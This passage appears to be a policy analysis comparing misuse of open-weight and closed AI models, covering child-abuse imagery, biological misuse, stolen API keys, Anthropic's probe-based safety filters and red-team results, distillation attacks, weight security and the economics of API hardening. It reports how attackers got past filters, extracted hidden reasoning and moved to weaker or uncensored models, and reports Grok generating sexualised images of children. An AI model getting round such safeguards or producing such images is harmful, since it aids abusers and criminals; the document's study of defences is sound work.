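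The problem has since spread to video. The IWF found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. An increase that large almost certainly reflects a real rise, though some of it may come from better searching. These totals don't show how many of the videos were made with open-weight models.

Arrest figures are evidence of how widely AI-generated images of child abuse circulate, but they don't identify the model either. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation across 19 countries against a group that shared such images. The main suspect was a Danish man who allegedly made the images and ran the website that distributed them.

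Individual prosecutions can be more informative. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make thousands of sexual images of children. The investigation began after Instagram reported his account for distributing images. The developer of Stable Diffusion could not see what he was doing. If he had kept the images to himself, as many offenders presumably do, he might never have appeared in any statistics.

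Closed services can also cause this harm on a large scale when their safeguards are weak. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days on the social network X, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of the others showed real women whose photographs users had altered without permission.

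xAI's case is a serious objection to any claim that keeping a model closed is enough to prevent sexual abuse imagery. The company had all the controls that open-weight developers lack and for a time used them badly. It was, however, able to restrict the feature for everyone once the scandal broke, and researchers could estimate the damage because the images were public. Nobody can do either for images that people make at home with Stable Diffusion.

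### Biological tests and biological incidents

Most of the evidence on open-weight models and biological weapons comes from tests. For example, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible. The results are evidence of what a skilled attacker could have got from the model, but not evidence that anyone tried.

Anthropic lists biological misuse among the activities it disrupted in the eight months to August 2026, so some people have tried to misuse a closed model in this way. The company counts attempts, and a person who asks for dangerous information may lack the laboratory, materials or patience to make a working weapon.

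Anthropic can read suspicious requests sent to Claude, but no company can read requests sent to a private copy of gpt-oss. This probably explains why, when these two bodies of evidence are compared directly, open-weight models appear dangerous in tests but harmless in practice, and closed models appear to be the ones that people misuse.

The few people who might attempt biological terrorism would have an unusually strong reason to avoid a monitored service. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a crime like spam, which many people commit and victims notice.

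### Why the record favours closed models

Each recorded case depends on two things: somebody misused a model, and somebody else found out. The ratio of closed to open-weight cases on record is therefore:

**recorded ratio = true ratio × (detection rate for closed models ÷ detection rate for open-weight models)**

Suppose investigators have recorded 40 cases of misuse involving closed models and 6 involving open-weight ones, and they detect 40% of all misuse of closed models. These numbers are invented. The true share of misuse that involves open-weight models depends heavily on how much of it investigators detect.

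| Share of open-weight misuse detected | True closed cases | True open-weight cases | Closed models' true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 15 | 87% |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| 2% | 100 | 300 | 25% |

The 46 recorded cases are compatible with closed models accounting for most misuse or only a quarter of it. The true share is unknown because no one has measured what fraction of misuse is detected for either closed or open models.

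There are good reasons to think that misuse of open-weight models is caught much less often than misuse of closed ones. De Gregorio explains that investigators struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model, because the user can switch off any watermark (a hidden signal in the output that identifies its source) and keeps the only records of how the model was used. A victim's security team may find malicious software but be unable to tell whether an AI wrote it, let alone which one.

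Providers also record misuse of closed models earlier. Anthropic, for example, can ban an account for a request that leads to nothing. People usually discover misuse of a downloaded model only when an attacker makes a mistake, breaks into a system that someone is watching, or distributes the result. A list of incidents will therefore include many failed or interrupted attempts that used closed models, and few that used open-weight ones.

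The small number of recorded cases is therefore some evidence, though weak, that misuse of open-weight models is rare. If criminals had moved to open-weight models in very large numbers, investigators would probably have found more of these models on seized computers and hacked servers, as Google did with UNC6508. Such evidence was easy enough to find in cases involving sexual images, where offenders widely use open-weight models.

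The many cases at Anthropic and Google do not show that an API is the riskier way to provide a model. Both companies have so many customers that many would be criminals even if each customer posed very little risk. A fair comparison would require knowing how many people use each kind of model, what share of them misuse it, and how much harm results. None of this is known for downloaded models. A provider that publishes its cases may also be better at catching criminals than one that publishes none.

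### Where a restriction could have mattered

The value of a restriction depends on what misusers would have done if it had been in place. Documented cases give a rough idea of this for each type of harm.

| Harm | Models on record | Likely effect of restricting new open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Mostly closed | Little on most recorded cases; possibly more on attackers whom closed models refuse |
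| Fraud and propaganda | Mostly closed, including some behind criminal products | Little, because older models already write well |
| Sexual images of children | Mostly open-weight, with some closed | Potentially large before the first releases; small now |
| Biological weapons | Tests of both kinds; reported misuse of Claude | Unknown |

A ban on new open-weight models would not have stopped the Russian spies, the ShinyHunters affiliates or most of the people in the Talos logs from using AI for hacking, because they were already using closed models. Better safeguards on those models might have stopped some of them. But the Spanish-speaking hacker's switch to an uncensored model suggests that more attackers will look for open-weight models as closed ones become harder to misuse. A ban that would have prevented very little misuse in 2026 could therefore become more useful later, provided the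 open-weight models already released were too weak for what those attackers wanted to do.

Restrictions on open-weight models have less scope to reduce fraud and propaganda. A scammer needs fluent messages in the victim's language, and models released years ago can write them. The most recent open-weight models might help a scammer automate more of the work, but so would the closed models that scammers already use.

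Sexual images are the clearest case in which earlier restrictions could have mattered, because offenders rely on altering a generator and using it in private. If developers had removed sexual material and pictures of children from the training data of the first widely used generators, or kept their weights private, many offenders would have had a worse tool, though some would have found another developer's model or misused a service like Grok. Restricting new releases would not achieve much today because the generators are already on too many computers, but it could still keep offenders from getting better video models.

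The record contains almost nothing about biological weapons, and that will probably remain true until something goes badly wrong. Private users don't produce evidence of their misuse, so a government deciding whether to restrict a dangerous biological model can't rely on a list of confirmed incidents. It has to decide mainly from tests of what the model can do and a judgement about how many people would want to misuse it.

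## How providers secure access to closed models

Providers of closed models try to prevent harmful use, such as a customer asking for help with a weapon. They also try to prevent theft of access, in which someone uses the model through someone else's account or key, and copying, in which someone steals the weights or uses the model's answers to train a rival model.

A control that works against one of these threats may do nothing about the others. For example, a safety filter might not stop a rival developer from copying a model's programming ability, or a thief from using a stolen key, because both can do so with harmless requests.

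| Control | Harmful use | Theft of access | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Keep some people out and help trace others | Little help if the thief has a real customer's key | Make fake accounts harder to open |
| Protection of access keys | Removes one way to act anonymously | Main defence | Removes one source of accounts |
| Filters for dangerous content | Main defence | No help | Little help, because most of the copied answers are harmless |
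| Monitoring across requests | Finds harm that no single request reveals | Can spot unusual use of a key | Main defence of an API |
| Hiding the model's detailed reasoning | No help | No help | Makes the answers less useful for training |
| Security of stored weights | Keeps the model behind its other safeguards | No help | Main defence against a complete copy |

### Identity checks and restricted access

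Anthropic asks some customers to prove who they are. It says its systems can trigger this check when they detect signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from a country it doesn't serve, and that it bans accounts that fail. In February 2026 it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most.

These checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy. Their main weakness is that someone other than the account holder may use the account. Anthropic found one account that was a resale service with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour using Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Checking the account holder's passport would have given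 Anthropic no information about that customer.

A provider can also keep its most capable models away from the general public. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, and as of September 2026 it had seen no attempts to copy either. This is encouraging, but would-be copiers had several other strong models to choose from. The drawback is that some legitimate researchers don't qualify for access.

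Anthropic now argues that approved-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, because a technical question often doesn't reveal what the person intends. It describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could have led to new medicines or new poisons. The company's filter let most of this through because it is designed to stop novices from making known weapons. To decide whether to help with such work, a provider needs to know something about the laboratory as well as the question.

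### Storm-2139 and the trade in stolen keys

An API key is a secret code that a customer's program sends with each request. The provider treats anyone who sends the code as the customer, and bills the customer for their use. Security researchers call the use of stolen keys to run AI models "LLMjacking" (Hackread, *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*).

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using stolen customer keys to generate illicit content through the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Customers had presumably left them there by mistake.

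Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 divided its work. Some members wrote software for abusing AI services. Others adapted it and sold it along with stolen access to those services, often at several price levels. Their customers then made images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented.

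In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. When the filings became public in January, members of the group started blaming each other. Some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers online. Several suspected members emailed those lawyers to inform on their associates. One message described a proxy service with more than 3,500 users.

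On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but kept their names private to protect possible criminal investigations. In the amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) made a claim under federal racketeering law and claims under Virginia law for trespass and interfering with its business.

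Stricter identity checks on new Azure customers would not have prevented this, because the accounts belonged to genuine businesses. Content filters should have stopped the group next, but its software got past them. Controls against copying models would not have helped either, because nobody copied one.

Even a provider whose own servers are perfectly secure depends on thousands of customers to protect their keys. Once the provider knows a key has been stolen, it can cancel it quickly, but this also cuts off the customer's own product until the customer installs a new one. Noticing the theft is harder. Anthropic describes how one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and another searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

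Microsoft's lawsuit alarmed the people it targeted, and the company considers it a powerful deterrent, but the trade in stolen access was still thriving in 2026.

### Filters on requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, gives the most detailed public measurements of a filter. Its filters detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains each filter on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not discuss.

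The newest system in the paper works in two stages. The first is a probe, a very small calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. It averages its scores over a run of text so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate AI model also scores it, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. Using both works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

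Most of the reduction in computation comes from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word, while even a small separate AI model used as a filter would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. In a month-long trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which uses more computation.

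The paper compares four designs. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and the researchers counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack method worked on more than five of the questions.

| Design | Computing cost, compared with the older filters | High-risk flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
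| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a better one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older filters' cost, not of the cost of running Claude. Anthropic's first published filters, from 2025, added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real requests. If the older filters in the table cost about as much as those, the new ones add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

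A refusal rate of 0.05% means that the filter would refuse one request in 2,000. Some of those requests are presumably dangerous, so the share of harmless requests it wrongly refuses is even lower. But it might often refuse a biologist's harmless requests, even if it almost never refuses someone asking for a recipe. In one of the paper's comparisons, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did.

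Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is a strong result, but one flaw is too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard statistical estimate puts the true rate between almost zero and 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, and the upper end is higher than the rate measured for the older filters. The test therefore gives much stronger evidence of lower cost than of greater safety.

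Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The best probe, used without a second filter, let through about 1.4% of them. A live attacker could get a larger share through by adjusting the attack after each failure, which a replay can't test.

Attackers who get past a model's safeguards may still get worse answers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers applied two methods that attackers had used to disguise their requests, its score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two methods worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's abilities less.

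These figures date from January 2026 and concern a model that Anthropic has since surpassed several times. They also cover only weapons of mass destruction. Most of the hackers in Cisco's logs had little trouble getting help from closed models, so a low failure rate on biological weapons does not show how well a provider stops ordinary cybercrime.

Other developers divide the work between stages differently. OpenAI first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, then runs a more thorough filter on those that do. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get past the safeguards.

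A strong filter on one model can also lead people to use another. Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about making bird flu better adapted to mammals. All the messages went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help. The filters didn't stop the project, but they limited what Claude contributed to it.

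### Monitoring, bans and shared warnings

Some harm can't be detected from a single conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app and didn't reveal that the studio was charging users to talk to people who didn't exist. A filter that checks one exchange at a time is unlikely to catch this, but an investigator who can see thousands of related accounts may recognise the scheme.

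Monitoring requires the provider to keep records of what customers do, but some businesses pay not to have such records kept. Anthropic considers at least basic record-keeping necessary to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. Investigators also need time to work out whether a burst of unusual traffic comes from a criminal, a rival or a customer with a new product.

Providers can easily ban accounts, but the effect often doesn't last. Anthropic found one resale network that was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account the company closed. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together.

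Providers can also warn each other. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures, so no single provider could see the whole operation. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and told Apple and Google about the apps. Such warnings help only if the companies that receive them act on them.

### Outside testing and rewards

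Anthropic pays outsiders, through the bug bounty company HackerOne, to look for flaws in its filters. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, have also attacked versions of the system.

The results depend on who does the testing. In the reward programme, nobody found a universal attack (a single method that worked on all eight questions) on the design that put a filter needing little computing power before a better one. Expert testers outside the programme found such attacks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A provider that relied on the reward programme alone would have thought its filter safer than it was.

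Rewards for reporting flaws help a provider learn about them, but they don't guarantee that the people reporting them mean well. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted.

### Copying through the API

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a normal way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. The answers are more useful if they include the large model's step-by-step reasoning, because the smaller model can then learn how to work through a problem. American AI companies object when a rival distils their models secretly and in breach of their terms of service.

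On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation attacks on Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mainly targeted Claude's abilities in programming, reasoning and using other software. OpenAI made similar allegations against DeepSeek in a letter to Congress that month.

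Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, traces of the infrastructure they used, and in some cases information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

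Lawfare reported that, in a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September report, which covers a later and longer period, Anthropic counted over five times as many exchanges by Alibaba. The daily averages below assume that Alibaba and Moonshot were active throughout their three months.

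| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

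Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a resale service through a shell company to collect such records.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability a company copied. Some exchanges were requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed to Claude from their own customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that copying could considerably improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies made.

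Anthropic has several defences against copying. Its detection systems look for large numbers of similar requests across coordinated accounts, since each request may look innocent alone. Claude also gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training but also shows honest users less of how the model reached its answer. This defence sometimes fails. One developer tested more than 12,000 requests designed to extract the reasoning. Anthropic's systems rejected the vast majority, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

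Safety controls can also help protect a model from being copied, though they don't stop the copier from turning to another model. Zhipu first tried to copy cyber abilities from Fable, but Fable's cyber safeguards interfered. It then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

A filter for dangerous content usually does little to stop others from copying a model's abilities. In Anthropic's research, a model trained on a leading model's answers could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject, apparently because better general reasoning helps with both. If the new model's developer then publishes its weights, anyone can use those abilities without Anthropic's safeguards.

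### The American memorandum and the Chinese replies

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent government departments memorandum NSTM-4 on distillation. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models. The government promised to share more information with AI companies, help them detect copying, and work with them on ways to hold the copiers accountable, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

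The memorandum, as quoted by Asia Times, acknowledged that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* called for specific ways to hold offenders accountable and for policy on the link between copying and access to advanced chips. The day before the memorandum came out, a House committee had advanced a stronger measure, a bill that would require a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

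The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency followed on September 8 with an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy for developing AI. According to Caixin Global (2026), they recommended that American providers detect and limit copying, change their responses to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with each other.

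The government's advisory and Anthropic's September report agree on the main point but differ in some details. Only the government named StepFun, and only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime. The government also said that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign is mostly about Claude Opus models.

Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times for its report on the June accusation. After the September advisory, the Chinese Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and said China's progress came from its own work (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

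Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Meta said it had used it throughout the training of Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model it released in August. But this doesn't answer the allegation that the Chinese companies used false identities and stolen payment cards and keys. Large-scale copying probably took place, since the accusations are detailed and come from several sources, but outsiders can't check which company was behind each account because the providers and the government hold the records.

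It is even harder to tell how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure the copying's importance to China's AI industry as a whole. Measuring it would require comparing a model trained with the copied answers to the same model trained without them, which only the Chinese developers could do.

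The law is also less clear about copying a model through distillation than about stolen access. Microsoft could sue Storm-2139 for breaking into its service. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had lobbied their government instead of suing over distillation because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines it.

### Guarding the weights

The measures described so far protect the API. Someone who steals the weights bypasses them and gets the complete model instead of an imitation.

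Providers have to keep the weights on many computers to serve millions of customers, and large providers also sell their models through other companies' clouds. Encryption protects a stored copy, but the processors have to decrypt the weights to use them. Some newer chips keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the processor, which makes them harder to read for someone with access to the rest of the machine.

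*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, listed 38 ways attackers might steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It proposed five levels of security, the highest intended to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states.

Because model weights are large files, providers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic announced such limits in 2025. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief would need a little over two hours to copy an 816-gigabyte model, the size of Muse Spark Open. At one megabyte a second, the copy would take more than nine days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Answers to customers are mostly short text, so the limit needn't slow them down much. It is more of a nuisance to researchers who move large files, and it gives smaller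 models less protection.

Anthropic also began requiring a second person's approval for some kinds of access to the weights. This makes it harder for one dishonest or careless employee to steal or leak them, but slows other employees' work. The company said at the time that its measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders working for them.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the US military and intelligence agencies to protect leading models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. It also requires companies to get the government's approval before disabling or changing an AI system that American forces depend on, so providers of those systems can no longer withdraw a model or change its safeguards on their own.

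Providers have published far less about how well they protect their weights than about how well their filters work. They have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since those details would help a thief. But a company can report how many attempts its filter stopped without explaining how to beat it, and no provider has published a comparable figure for attempted weight theft.

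## How restrictions change providers' reasons to secure their APIs

A restriction on open-weight releases prevents more misuse when APIs stop more of the people who turn to them in place of open-weight models. The restriction can also change how much misuse providers choose to stop, because it changes what they gain from hardening their APIs. Hardening means spending money and effort to make an API more difficult to misuse, break into or copy from. Some effects of a restriction would lead providers to harden more, and others less.

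### The provider's share of the loss

Computer scientists Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that security often fails because the people who guard a system don't bear all the losses when it fails.

A provider has a financial reason to keep improving its API's security as long as each extra dollar spent saves it at least a dollar. Its losses from poor security include stolen computing time, lost customers, a damaged reputation and possible lawsuits. If a criminal uses the model to lock a hospital's files, the provider doesn't bear most of the hospital's losses, so it spends less on security than the hospital would like.

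Suppose an unprotected API would let people do *D* million dollars of harm a year, and spending *x* million dollars on hardening cuts that harm to D ÷ (1 + x). If the provider bears a share *s* of the harm, its costs are lowest when it spends:

**x = √(s × D) − 1**

The table uses an invented value of 100 for D.

| Share of the harm that counts in the decision | Spending on hardening | Harm that remains | Total cost to everyone |
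|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the best choice for society) | $9 million | $10 million | $19 million |
| 25% | $4 million | $20 million | $24 million |
| 9% | $2 million | $33 million | $35 million |

If the provider in the second row raised its spending by $5 million, from $4 million to $9 million, it would save itself only $2.5 million and everyone else $7.5 million.

The formula for the remaining harm is a simple case of one that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed in 2002 for computer security breaches. They showed that, for formulas of this kind, a firm should never spend more on security than about 37% of the loss it expects.

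*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies similar mathematics to a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the travel agency pays for the mistake, not the provider.

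The provider still gains from a safer model because it can charge more for it. But the firms keep part of the benefit when they negotiate the fee, so the provider may spend too little. The firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's combined profit, because each can win sales from the others by cutting the cost of accidents.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. It also assumes that whoever bears the loss from an accident is a customer of the provider, who can pay more for a safer AI model. But a ransomware victim usually has no contract with the provider. Providers therefore probably underspend more on preventing misuse than on preventing everyday errors.

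### Displacement

If a restriction denies people an open-weight model, some will try an API instead. Suppose misuse of open-weight models does another $300 million of harm a year, and a restriction sends everyone responsible to the API in the example. D rises from 100 to 400, and a provider that bears a quarter of the harm now does best by spending $9 million.

| Situation | Spending on hardening | Harm through the API | Harm through open-weight models | Total harm |
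|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $4 million | $20 million | $300 million | $320 million |
| Restriction, same hardening | $4 million | $80 million | $0 | $80 million |
| Restriction, more hardening | $9 million | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |

The extra hardening halves the harm that remains after the restriction. But twice as much harm is done through the API as before the restriction, so anyone who judged the restriction by the provider's incident reports would think it had failed.

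A restriction might also increase the share of the harm that the provider bears. If only a few companies offered a capable model, investigators could more easily work out whose model a criminal had used, and that company would find it harder to avoid blame.

There is little direct evidence that restricting open-weight models pushes misuse towards APIs. The clearest switch in Cisco's logs went the other way, when one model refused a hacker's request and the hacker moved to an uncensored one. Still, people seem to use whatever route stays open. When Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher's work on bird flu on its stronger models, the researcher did the work on weaker ones.

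The effect would also vary by crime. Most hackers on record already use closed models, so a restriction would move few of them to the APIs. Many more people make sexual images with open-weight generators, but they can keep using the generators they have. In both cases D would rise much less than in the example.

### Futility

An API that refuses a harmful request may protect nobody if the user can turn to an equally good open-weight model. If 80% of the people it turns away do the same harm with an open-weight model, hardening the API prevents only a fifth as much harm as it would if none of them did. In the example with D at 100, the best level of spending for society then falls from $9 million to about $3.5 million.

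That is slightly less than the $4 million the provider would choose out of self-interest. Its reputation suffers when a criminal uses its model, and blocking the criminal prevents that harm even if the criminal switches to someone else's model. The criminal's ability to switch therefore weakens the provider's public-spirited reasons for securing its API much more than its selfish ones.

The provider of a closed model can argue that restraint on its part would achieve little because criminals can already download open weights. Developers of open-weight models can make the same argument because criminals already misuse closed models. Each may be right about its own restraint, even if restraint by both would achieve a lot. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available, so it's possible that neither company has measured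 the risk it calls small.

The argument also assumes that people switch easily from closed models to open-weight ones. Some criminals pay for stolen access to closed models when they could download an open-weight one for free, which suggests that many would rather not switch. Open-weight models also do worse on long attacks, so an API's refusal to help with one still hinders the attacker. The refusal also leaves a record that may help the provider catch the person later.

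OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan predicts that the most advanced cyber abilities won't stay with a few American companies for long, and proposes giving trusted defenders wider access to them. Defenders could use that access whether or not criminals later got an equally capable model.

### Competition

Refusals also lose honest customers. A filter has to make decisions about ambiguous requests, and a provider that cares only about profit should refuse one when:

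**p × ℓ > q × m**

Here *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, and *ℓ* is the provider's own loss if it helps with a harmful request. *q* is the chance that the customer leaves after a refusal, and *m* is the profit the provider would have made from that customer.

Suppose one ambiguous request in a thousand is harmful, and helping with a harmful one costs the provider $100,000. Answering an ambiguous request then costs the provider $100 on average. If a customer worth $2,000 has a 10% chance of leaving for an open-weight model when refused, a refusal costs $200 on average, so the provider answers. If restrictions on open-weight releases cut that chance to 2%, a refusal costs $40, and the provider refuses.

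Hugging Face's staff switched to an open-weight model when closed providers blocked their investigation of the July break-in. Such switching may still have little effect on providers' revenue, because filters as accurate as Anthropic's newest published one refuse very few requests.

Economists have mostly studied competition over how fast companies develop AI. This competition affects API hardening indirectly, since engineers working on the next model can't also work on safeguards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews the research. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken developers' incentives for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in 2026 that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts it towards speed. Both results suggest an industry with fewer rivals would take more care.

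*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three reasons why developers race: they discount the future, they don't bear the harm that falls on others, and they want to win the contest. A restriction on open weights might weaken the contest, but it would not make developers bear more of the harm to others, which is the problem Anderson and Moore identified.

Fewer open rivals could also make it harder for developers to slow down together. In a 2026 model that the paper also reviews, Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms have more trouble pacing themselves when they can hide their capabilities. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so if a restriction led its developer to keep the next one private, competitors would know less about how far ahead or behind they were.

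A provider with few rivals also has less reason to improve its service. AI Frontiers warned that keeping open models behind the frontier would leave users dependent on a handful of companies whose systems they couldn't inspect or control, and would make AI less trustworthy and less secure. That worry is reasonable for the kinds of security customers care about, such as the privacy of their data. Competition probably does much less for security that protects other people, because a customer such as a law firm has little reason to pay extra for a filter that stops somebody else from making a nerve agent.

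### Copying

If rivals use an API's answers to train their own models, the provider loses revenue. It bears that loss itself, so it has a much stronger reason to prevent copying than to prevent misuse. In the example, a provider that expected copying to cost it $100 million would spend $9 million to prevent it. It would spend only $4 million to prevent $100 million of harm from misuse, because it bears only a quarter of that harm.

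The money providers spend to stop others from copying their models may do little to prevent misuse. Hiding a model's detailed reasoning, for example, doesn't make its answers less useful to someone writing ransomware. Identity checks, such as those Anthropic tightened in February 2026, can help prevent both copying and misuse.

Safeguards against misuse can also protect a provider's revenue by making its model harder to copy. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards interfered with Zhipu's copying. In such cases, the provider has a selfish reason to maintain safeguards that mainly benefit other people.

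Preventing copying can reduce misuse later, too, because it can help keep dangerous abilities out of open-weight models trained on the provider's answers.

A restriction on open weights would only slightly weaken providers' motive to prevent copying. A copier that couldn't publish its model could still sell access through an API, and the original provider would still lose customers. And if the restriction applied only in the United States, the Chinese companies accused of copying could continue to publish their models.

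### Outside research

Open weights let people outside the leading companies study how models fail. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that weaknesses found in open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. A closed provider can therefore learn about its own flaws from research it didn't fund.

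This research affects how much protection a provider gets for its money. Suppose it makes each dollar of hardening twice as effective, so that the harm in the example becomes 100 ÷ (1 + 2x). A provider that bears a quarter of the harm would then spend about $3 million instead of $4 million, and the remaining harm would fall from $20 million to about $14 million. A restriction that ended the research could make providers spend more and still leave their APIs less secure.

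Attackers can learn from the same weaknesses. Someone who finds a flaw in a downloaded model can practise using it without a provider watching, then try it on a closed model. Outside research helps on balance only if providers fix the flaws before many people exploit them.

Research on open weights is also a limited guide to API security, because outsiders can't study a provider's service-side safeguards by downloading a different company's model. Providers can invite testers to attack those safeguards, as Anthropic does, but then the provider decides who gets access.

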